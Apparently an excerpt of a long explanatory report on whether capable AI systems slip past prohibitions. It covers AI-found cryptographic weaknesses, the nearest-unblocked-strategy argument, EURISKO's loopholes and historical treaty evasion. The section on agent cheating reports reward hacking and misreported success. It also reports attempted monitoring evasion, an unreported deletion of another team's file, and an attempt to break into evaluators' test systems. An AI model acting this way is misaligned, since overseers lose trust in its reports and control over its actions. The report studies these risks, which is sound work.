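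The attack on HAWK was easier to check than the speed-up on AES. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. For a modest speed-up like the one on AES, a formal proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

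HAWK is a form of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. These machines use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break RSA and other common methods. Nobody has built one that large, but cryptographers have spent years designing replacements in case somebody does. The US standards agency NIST has already published several.

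In November Anthropic produced results about lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie several of the NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of outside cryptographers, reviewed them in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is an attack for quantum computers. It implies that enlarging the standards in a certain way would increase security much more slowly than experts had believed. At current sizes, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. CIRG expects others to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice.

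Anthropic's search found no better attack on a less efficient family of lattice methods, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that those methods are secure. A failed attack by a capable AI system can therefore be a reason to trust a barrier, if the system's developer publishes what it tried and how hard it tried, as CIRG has asked AI companies to do.

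#### The findings of December 2026

The summer and autumn discoveries concerned proposed, shortened or future systems. On 2 December the NSA (the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography "currently in use". In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

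The companies are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The British government confirmed part of their account. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said it was separate from the lattice results and would not say whether exploiting it required a quantum computer.

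Because of the secrecy, outsiders have only hints. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote after a briefing that people should assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method. According to Bloomingbit's summary, the Financial Times reported that the discoveries do not break RSA-2048, a version common in online finance. Both could be right, since a method can be weaker than people thought and still be impractical to break. Before the companies' statement, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The statement itself does not describe a complete break of a system in use.

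There is no public evidence that anyone has defeated these barriers in the sense used here, which would require reading protected messages without the key. But the people who designed and tested the methods in public had missed the weaknesses, as premise 1 predicts. Intelligence agencies sometimes know things that academic cryptographers don't, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is some evidence against that, but not decisive. If the British assessment is right, experts could recognise the discovery as valid once they saw it. That suggests the system searched better than people had, and is no sign of strong uncontainability.

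Nobody outside a small group yet knows whether the researchers used a new method or improved an old one. The difference matters a lot to designers of cryptographic systems, because longer keys may restore the security margin if the models only made a known attack faster, but might help very little if they found a different way to solve the underlying problem.

#### How people are replacing the weakened methods

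Anthropic and OpenAI say that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum replacement standards, which rely on different mathematics. The British and US agencies see no immediate threat, and Whitehouse does not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He estimates that post-quantum methods already protect about 70 percent of British internet traffic. Software updates will switch most people to these methods automatically.

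Replacement is slower for large organisations because they have to find every place where they use an old method, including in equipment they may have to throw away. An executive order of June 2026 had given US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. After the disclosure, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up immediately. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the NSA tells them to find and remove several unapproved methods, and suggests longer RSA keys as a stopgap where they can't yet upgrade. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, support Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its target of 2030 for the highest-priority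 systems, but Whitehouse warned that its dates "aren't optional".

This response was possible because cryptographers had prepared for a different danger, quantum computers. The different mathematics they chose for the new standards also protected against weaknesses they had not imagined. The cryptographer Matthew Green had already pointed out in July that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world was in the middle of changing them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Designers can evidently protect against some attacks without foreseeing them, but these designers were also lucky, since the new weaknesses could have been in the replacements. The lattice results are one reason CIRG recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and building systems that let people quickly swap one method for another.

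Replacing an encryption method protects only future messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If someone copied a file last year and its encryption is broken in 2030, they will be able to read their copy despite any later upgrade. Even a prompt response can therefore come too late for data an attacker has already stored, which makes premise 4 harder to assess for secrets than for locked doors.

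The order of events also favoured the defenders. Researchers were looking for weaknesses, their models helped find some, and the companies told the government before the public. None of this tests premise 5, because a system trying to get past an encrypted barrier would have a reason to keep such a discovery secret, and its developers might then have no warning.

Governments may also limit the search for weaknesses. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptographic research and limits on what customers of commercial AI can do. Soghoian thinks telling AI companies to stop such research would be unwise and would not work. Anthropic and OpenAI cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's similar argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

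### New records by known methods

Other achievements of 2026 needed no new method. An RSA key contains a very large number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can break the key. To measure progress, researchers try to factor a published set of such numbers. The record had been 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, published by PostQuantum.com, describes how it was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

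Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Designers have long expected short keys to fail this way, and the 2,048-bit keys in common use are much harder to break. By the usual formula for the best published factoring method, a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. Better software and more machines won't make up that difference soon, but a new factoring method might, so a mathematical discovery would worry cryptographers more than another factoring record.

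AI-assisted searches have also found new elliptic curves, a type of equation. The rank of a curve measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, in Quanta Magazine, reports that these searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A designer who knew the technique could have foreseen that more searching might produce curves like these, but could not have named one. The record does not threaten elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses such curves differently.

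Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same reliance on old ideas when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Staff graded the output by hand, and no model did any task to the standard they expect of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

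This finding seems at odds with the proofs from the same month. Part of the explanation may be that Epoch tested fewer than ten models on the work of one organisation, and that companies have stronger models they haven't released. But the tasks also differ. A system working on a theorem can try thousands of approaches and use a proof checker to discard the failures, so it needs only one good idea. No comparable tool can check whether a research report addresses the right question. If this explanation is correct, current systems are most likely to find unforeseen options where success is easy to recognise, because poor taste in ideas is less of a handicap there. Encryption is such a case, because an attacker who has guessed the right key can usually tell at once. Persuading a particular guard fits less well, because a failed attempt may end the conversation.

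An AI system can also threaten a constraint without originality, because a faster version of an old attack is enough if the designers left too small a margin. Epoch's result is reassuring mainly about barriers that already have a wide margin against every known method, and many experts had believed that the mathematics covered by the December findings had such a margin.

### Discoveries about the physical world

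Go, mathematics and most of cryptography are formal domains, in which the rules are fixed and a computer can work out the consequences of a move without a physical experiment. Discoveries about drugs and materials are different because a drug or material may not behave as the program predicts.

An early example is halicin, an antibiotic found with a neural network. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, trained the network on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to search a library of about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. Halicin, as the team named it, was one of the molecules the network selected. Other researchers had once studied it as a diabetes treatment. It killed a wide range of bacteria and worked in infected mice. Its structure was unlike that of ordinary antibiotics, and chemists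 who already had the molecule had not noticed that it could kill bacteria.

Halicin supports premise 1 outside formal domains, because people already had the molecule and had overlooked its usefulness. But when the team tested the 99 most promising molecules, only 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. The researchers had to grow bacteria to find out which of the program's predictions were wrong. A system that needed a new substance to get past a constraint would also have to run experiments unless its predictions were much better, and each round would give people another chance to notice the attempt.

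## Why banning known actions leaves close substitutes

A program that discovers something experts missed threatens a constraint only if the constraint allows the program to use the discovery. Premise 2 is true of any list of forbidden actions, so whether such a list works depends largely on whether the system finds an unlisted action that serves its aims just as well (premise 3).

### The best action that remains

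Suppose a system always takes the available action that scores highest on some measure, such as profit. If that action does harm, people may ban it, along with any similar actions they can think of. The ban doesn't change the measure, so the system switches to the highest-scoring action that isn't banned, which may be just as harmful.

For example, a company tells a purchasing program to buy a part as cheaply as possible. One supplier charges $80 because it dumps its waste in a river, and its sister firm, which does the same, charges $81. The cheapest clean supplier charges $95. If the company bans the first supplier by name, the program buys from the sister firm for a dollar more, and the river is no cleaner.

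The ban prevents harm only if the best harmless action scores higher than every harmful action outside B. The company can achieve this by banning every dirty supplier that charges less than $95, but it has to find them all first. If it found a clean supplier that charges $79, it would need no ban.

Yudkowsky called an option like the sister firm the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option most similar to a forbidden one that the ban doesn't cover. Substitutes tend to be close because actions similar to the forbidden one often score well for the same reasons. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. It starts by telling jokes and helping people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug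 that is not on the list, then to paying humans to hand out heroin. The programmers widen the penalty each time. Finally, when it is too powerful for anyone to edit, it considers altering human brains to produce their own opiates.

Yudkowsky describes the process in rounds. In round *i*, the AI ranks actions by a measure U*ᵢ*, and people dislike its best available action, X*ᵢ*. The programmers add a penalty P*ᵢ*, which gives a new measure U*ᵢ*₊₁, and the AI's behaviour looks acceptable again. Then the AI becomes able to think of more actions, and its best action becomes X*ᵢ*₊₁, which differs from X*ᵢ* just enough to escape P*ᵢ*. Every patch appears to work because the programmers test it before the AI's set of possible actions next expands.

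A penalty is also weaker than a ban. If the programmers subtract 100 points for an action that scores 150 points more than any alternative, the AI will still choose it.

### When the problem recurs

Yudkowsky expects the pattern to recur under three conditions:

- The system picks actions for their results, or searches in some other way that can turn up a similar action with the same appeal when people block the first one.
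- The domain is rich, so nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden action.
- People cannot give the system an exact definition of what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because anyone can check that, if the centre square is banned, no other square serves the same purpose. Chess meets the second condition, since nobody can list all the good moves, but it fails the third, since programmers can define checkmate exactly and let the program choose its moves. Yudkowsky adds that a very early, badly designed chess program might still replace a banned move with a close substitute. If it kept throwing away its queen on the right edge of the board and its programmers forbade that, it might start throwing it away on the left edge.

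In a comment on the Arbital page, the researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of this argument but questioned who would build such a system. He thought a design that maximises X while ruling out a few bad ways of getting X was so obviously hopeless that sensible engineers would choose another. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced systems of any design would end up searching a rich domain for the highest-scoring option. Neither could find a sharper point of disagreement. Christiano's reply does limit the argument, which applies only to the extent that a system searches for results and people correct it one prohibition at a time. Yudkowsky recommends letting an AI use only approved kinds of action instead of removing known dangers from an ever-growing set of options.

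### The arithmetic of missed routes

How likely is a list to have a gap? Suppose there are *n* harmful routes and the designers miss each one with probability *m*, independently of the others. The chance that they catch all of them is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*, so the chance that at least one stays open is

1 − (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*.

If designers have a 1 percent chance of missing any given route (*m* = 0.01), they have a 63 percent chance of leaving at least one of 100 routes open. With 1,000 routes, the chance is over 99.9 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent with 1,000 routes, they would have to miss only about one route in 100,000.

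A second reviewer can greatly reduce the chance of a gap. If two people each miss 1 percent of routes and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given route 1 time in 10,000, and the chance that they both miss at least one of 1,000 routes falls to about 10 percent. But people with similar training overlook similar things, and no number of reviewers would catch a route like the 10th-century air conditioner.

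The formula gives the chance that a gap exists, but premise 3 also requires the system to find it. If the system has a one-in-ten chance of finding each open route, its chance of finding at least one is about 10 percent with 100 routes in total and 63 percent with 1,000. A more capable system would have a better chance because it would overlook fewer gaps and have more routes to choose from.

The assumption of independence matters even more, and it doesn't hold for a barrier. Suppose all 1,000 routes need a network connection, and the designers remove the connection instead of listing the routes. There is a 1 percent chance that they do it badly, for instance by forgetting a wireless card. Each route still has a 1 percent chance of staying open, but the routes all stay open or close together, so the chance that at least one is open is 1 percent, compared with more than 99.9 percent for the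 list. The average number of open routes is 10 in both cases, but the barrier's average comes from a 1 percent chance of leaving all 1,000 open.

The benefit shrinks quickly if some routes bypass the barrier. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 1 percent for the barrier and for each item on the list.

| Harmful routes | How the designers block them | Chance that at least one stays open |
|---|---|---|
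| 100 | One by one | 63% |
| 1,000 | One by one | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | One barrier for all | 1% |
| 1,000 | One barrier for 990, the other 10 one by one | 10% |
| 1,000 | One barrier for 900, the other 100 one by one | 64% |

In the last row, the barrier stops nine-tenths of the routes, but the designers are hardly safer than if they had faced only the remaining hundred with no barrier. By this calculation, barriers are better than lists only when designers have good grounds to think that nearly every harmful route passes through the same point. This may be easy to establish for an attack that needs a network cable. It is much harder for persuasion, because almost any contact with people could provide a route.

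### EURISKO and the naval war game

A computer program called EURISKO won a tournament in 1981. The organisers rewrote the rules to remove its tricks, and it won again in 1982. Its creator, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, described the wins in two 1983 papers, *EURISKO* and *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*. The second also describes some of the tactics that the organisers outlawed.

The game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of futuristic ships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and then fight each other, in this case over six knockout rounds. More than a hundred pages of rules set out what everything cost and how the parts of a ship affected each other. Tactics hardly mattered, so the better fleet usually won. Each ship had about 50 features, most with around ten possible settings, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody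 could have checked all the combinations. The game's publishers had used linear programming to look for the best fleet and were convinced that it consisted of about 20 enormous ships. Most of the entrants brought something similar.

Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He typed in 146 concepts, such as armour and agility, and gave EURISKO a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the fleet and simulated a battle between two versions, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then compared the winner with the loser and tried to extract a rule of thumb for future designs. The changes were random at first. After a while EURISKO had rules favouring more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour, which guided further changes.

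EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours on this work by the time Lenat wrote his paper. After about every 12 hours of running time, he looked through the results, threw out rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five were of the same slow, heavily armoured type, with many small weapons instead of one huge gun. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 ships sank 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost five. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later ones gave up almost as quickly.

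The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO had found the idea by accident, when a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle after the rest of its fleet had sunk. If Lenat were losing, he could leave this ship at the front, withdraw and repair all the others, and in effect restart the battle as many times as he liked. When he pointed this out to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without a fight.

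#### New rules and a new fleet

For 1982 the organisers banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. They also banned a design for fighters that could reach the battle without a carrier, and slowed down a manoeuvre in which damaged warships swapped places with fuel ships at the rear. Lenat reports that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

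Lenat told the journalist Johnson (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984) that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. That would have been too little time in the first year to design a winning fleet. But many of EURISKO's general rules of thumb still applied, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs, and its new fleet won.

This roughly fits Yudkowsky's pattern, but the substitute was not very similar to the original. Most ships in the 1981 fleet were slow and heavily armoured, whereas most in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. Designers who block each known trick and its close variants may therefore miss the substitute. This is consistent with the formal version of the argument, which predicts only that the system will take the best remaining action, whether or not it resembles the banned one.

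When he wrote his paper, Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 rules. He later told Johnson that the organisers had asked him not to compete again and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won, so he stayed away. Their threat ruled out every winning strategy, including those nobody had discovered, but it worked only because Lenat wanted the tournaments to continue.

#### Loopholes and doubts

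Lenat credited EURISKO with finding "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen, not with learning much about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of sailors to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 sailors and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship fought as well as before.

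He thought any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to have rough edges like this. Anyone who regulates an AI system with a rulebook should likewise expect the rules to interact in ways they did not intend. But the story is less relevant to physical barriers, because the trick with the 101 sailors depended on how the rulebook calculated casualties and would not have protected the crew of a real ship.

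Later writers have questioned how much EURISKO contributed. Lenat had reason to promote it, and he never released the code, so for decades nobody could repeat the experiment. Some suspect he won mainly because he could simulate thousands of battles while other players rolled dice and looked up the results by hand. Some also say his opponents kept to the spirit of the game while he played only to win. If so, an ordinary search program might have done as well. That would make EURISKO less important in the history of AI, but the rulebook would be no sounder, since a simpler program could have found the loopholes too.

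*eurisko lives*, a post on a forum for Traveller players, reports that Lenat's archived files became public after his death and that enthusiasts have got Eurisko running on a simulated 1980s computer. At the time of the post, they had promised to release the Traveller material but had not yet done so. The second win is less well documented than the first. Pete, a player who tried to reconstruct both tournaments about 35 years later, had a listing of the 1981 fleet but was still asking where he could find the 1982 one. This is unfortunate because the 1982 fleet tested whether the new rules had closed the gaps.

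### How often AI agents cheat

Lenat noticed that the recorded value of one rule of thumb in EURISKO kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. Johnson explains that the rule looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. AI researchers now call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score or appears to finish a task without doing what people wanted.

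The security company Gray Swan measures how often current AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, do this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

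Gray Swan's measure covers more than fooling a scoring system. Faisal describes an agent asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model analysed tried to cheat at least sometimes in AISI's cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter a good deal. The large differences among Google's models in the Gray Swan results fit that explanation. AISI also warns that the danger could grow even if models don't cheat more often, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

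Rates in ordinary use may be lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. Severe attempts to avoid monitoring were about as common. These figures are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because they count different behaviour and most users do not set tasks designed to reveal cheating.

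#### What happens when people forbid it

Only one of these studies comes close to testing the effect of a list of forbidden actions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. Under the first, which did not mention cheating, models attempted to cheat on 33.0 percent of tasks. Under the second, which told them to solve the puzzles legitimately and named some actions to avoid, the rate fell to 18.6 percent. Under the third, which gave a numbered list of prohibited actions and warned that the test was monitored and that any violation would mean automatic failure, it was 8.5 percent.

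The number of honest puzzle solutions rose from 132 with no instructions to 174 with the strictest ones. Many of the models had a harmless action that was nearly as good as cheating, so even an imperfect prohibition changed their choice.

The strictest instructions differed from the milder ones in several ways, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the longer list from that of the threat. The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.2 percent to 8.7 percent under the milder instructions and to zero under the strictest. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 30.4 to 69.6 percent under the milder instructions, then fell to zero under the strictest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate stayed at 13.0 percent throughout.

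As the instructions became stricter, the remaining cheating shifted from one kind of action to another. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirect the tendency to cheat without removing it. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the new kind of action was also on the list. The models broke the rule, whereas Yudkowsky's imaginary AI always found something that the rule did not cover. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports more generally that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their written reasoning.

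So the cheating rates are weaker evidence for premise 2 than they may appear. They show that current models often disregard a written prohibition, which would be a problem even if the list were complete. A barrier doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in the same way. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple changes to the test environment cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The models completed as many tasks as before. Kouremetis and colleagues likewise regard instructions as an easy first layer that cannot replace controls on the environment.

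### Learning the point of a prohibition

People rarely need a complete list of forbidden actions. A child scolded for breaking a white vase understands that he shouldn't break the blue ones either. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that AI systems might learn in the same way, by treating prohibitions as examples of a general rule and inferring the rule from them.

Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they add a rule about blue vases. A robot that took each rule literally could go on to break a vase of every other colour, but one that looked for what the rules had in common would soon conclude that it should not break vases. Armstrong hopes that a system with enough varied examples could go much further and infer rules nobody had given it, such as one against imprisoning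 small children. He presents this as an open question, and one of his worries is that the system might learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

Unlike a list of banned actions, a learned concept would, if it worked, block many routes together, including some that its designers had never considered. But a system that had learned the wrong concept might leave many routes open at once.

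Any set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose reviewers catch a system cheating 50 times and mark each case as forbidden. The system could infer that it should not cheat, or that it should not cheat in ways that reviewers notice. Both rules fit all 50 cases and differ only in the cases that nobody has caught. Learning will probably favour the intended rule when it is the simpler one, as with vases, but the intended rule is not guaranteed to be simpler.

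Yudkowsky doubts that examples could cover enough cases. On Arbital he points out that "poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated. People may therefore think they have given a simple instruction when it would take enormous effort to spell out. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and can use words like "poisonous" and "cheating" much as people do, without having to build the concept from a few dozen labelled cases.

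But a system can understand a prohibition without following it. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. It also found apparent failures of understanding. When researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said the action had been allowed.

The Gray Swan results are the best evidence in Armstrong's favour. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train models on them. A model that cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs must therefore be applying something it learned elsewhere to situations that are at least partly new. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

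In Thaman's benchmark, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman interprets this to mean that training suppresses cheating only while the model can reach an honest solution. We would expect this from the formal argument, because a prohibition is under most strain when the best harmless action achieves very little. AISI saw an extreme case when it accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat, and even tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from outside. That attempt failed because the systems were secure.

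Examples of forbidden behaviour can spread it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Nearly all of them copied a cheat when the record labelled it as accepted, and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". They apparently learned from the example that the cheat was possible, and gave much less weight to the rejection.

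Vaid's agents read the examples while working rather than being trained on them, so this is not quite a test of Armstrong's proposal. Training on large numbers of labelled cases could produce a very different result, and the low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that some kinds of training do. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent per run, the chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs is about 55 percent, assuming the runs are independent.

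## Historical rules overtaken by new weapons and new products

The organisers of EURISKO's tournament could rewrite their rules every year, and only a game was at stake. Governments had far more at stake when they tried to control weapons and banks, but new weapons and financial products still overtook some of their rules. If human rivals could get around rules that capable people wrote carefully, a superintelligence could presumably do so more easily.

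Whether history supports that inference depends partly on whether the new weapon or product surprised the people who wrote the rule, or they knew about it and left it out. It also depends on whether someone outran the rule, bringing about what it was meant to prevent without breaking its wording, or broke it. We learn very little about gaps in treaties when a government simply breaks one.

### German rockets and the Treaty of Versailles

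In 1919 the victors of the First World War imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany. Its weapons clauses, which appear in the US Office of the Historian's *Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*, limited the number of guns, mortars and rifles and banned tanks and poison gas. They did not mention rockets, which armies had lost interest in because artillery had become so accurate.

Walter Dornberger, who ran the German army's rocket programme, said in a 1962 talk, *The German V-2*, that the army began studying rockets in the autumn of 1929 because it wanted a superior weapon that the Treaty of Versailles did not prohibit. Progress was slow. The army built its first test stand in 1932, and on Christmas Eve the engineers lit an engine with a torch on a long stick and blew up the stand.

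In March 1936 Dornberger set the requirements for the missile later named the V-2. It was to carry 100 times as much explosive as Germany's most famous long-range gun and fly twice as far. This required an engine with 55,000 pounds of thrust, but the largest his team had built produced 3,300. The missile first flew successfully in October 1942, and the army first used it in September 1944, 15 years after the study began. By 1943 the research station at Peenemünde employed almost 17,000 people. Dornberger's team made about 60,000 changes to the design between the time they thought it was ready for mass production and the end of the war.

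The historian Michael Neufeld disputes the common account that Germany built rockets because the Allies forgot to ban them in the Treaty of Versailles. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program*, he says that the treaty's omission of rockets "was unimportant" and calls the contrary view "entrenched mythology". The dates support him. The Office of the Historian's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)* records that in March 1935 Germany announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, although the treaty allowed ten. Dornberger set his rocket requirements a year later, when his government was already openly breaking the treaty.

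The Treaty of Versailles may not have left a gap for rockets. It ordered Germany to close every place that made, stored or designed "any war material whatever", except for factories the Allies had approved. That seems to cover a secret army workshop for military rockets. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, reports that Karl Becker, the head of the army's ballistics section, first recommended the rockets for delivering poison gas, which was also illegal.

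The treaty probably did influence the programme in another way. According to the British history, the army hoped rockets would make up for a shortage of artillery that the treaty had caused. By Hitler's count in 1935, Germany had handed over 59,897 cannon and heavy-gun barrels. The Allies had taken the guns away as well as forbidding them, and ten years later the army was still short enough of artillery to look for a substitute. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the substitute took 15 years to arrive.

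The Allies wanted the treaty to prevent another German war of aggression. The V-2, which the treaty did not mention, had little to do with the treaty's failure. Germany started the war in 1939 with tanks, aircraft and ordinary guns, five years before it used a V-2. Neufeld considers the missile's military impact minor. It killed about 5,000 people, while the Allies could kill several times as many in a single night of bombing.

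Britain also had a warning in November 1939, when an anonymous correspondent sent its naval attaché in Oslo a report that mentioned both the rocket experiments and Peenemünde. Some officials suspected a hoax because one person seemed to know too much, and British intelligence learned almost nothing more about the rockets for three years.

### Submarines and merchant ships

The rules for attacking merchant ships were much older than the submarine. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning but had to give a merchant ship the chance to surrender. It could then search the merchant ship and seize illegal cargo. In some circumstances it could sink the ship, but only after making sure the crew were safe.

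These rules assumed that the attacker could safely wait in the open. A submarine that gave a warning lost its only advantage, and on the surface it was so fragile that a merchant ship could ram it or sink it with a gun. It also had no room for a rescued crew.

The people who wrote the rules knew about submarines. Russia proposed a ban at the Hague peace conference of 1899, but the delegates voted it down. Many thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. At the next conference, in 1907, a Belgian delegate warned that a submarine could destroy a magnificent ship and a thousand lives in a few moments. The delegates still agreed on laws of naval war that did not mention submarines.

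At the start of the war in 1914, German submarines mostly followed the rules. They attacked few merchant ships, and before sinking one they fired a warning shot, searched the ship and got the crew to safety. Meanwhile Britain was arming its merchant ships. It assured other countries that the guns were purely defensive, but told captains to fire on any submarine obviously chasing them with hostile intent, even if it had not attacked. In February 1915, after Britain had in effect blockaded Germany, the Germans declared a zone around the British Isles in which they would sink merchant ships without warning. That May one of their submarines sank the liner *Lusitania*. American protests brought back some restraint, but Germany abandoned it in early 1917. German submarines sank over 5,000 ships during the war, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025).

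After the First World War, submarines were no longer a surprise. Britain proposed banning them at a conference in 1921–22, but other naval powers refused. According to the Naval Submarine League, the conference could not agree to abolish submarines or limit their number because several countries thought they needed them. It therefore restated the old rules of conduct in a treaty that never took effect. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 restated them again. It barred any warship, "whether surface vessel or submarine", from sinking a merchant ship before putting everyone on board in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship resisted or persistently refused to stop.

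A 1936 protocol confirmed this rule. Hoffman writes in *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare* that it bound 48 nations, which consistently violated it in the Second World War. Hitler ordered his navy to obey it on the day Britain declared war, but Germany began making exceptions within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz partly for breaking the submarine rules, but gave him no prison time for it.

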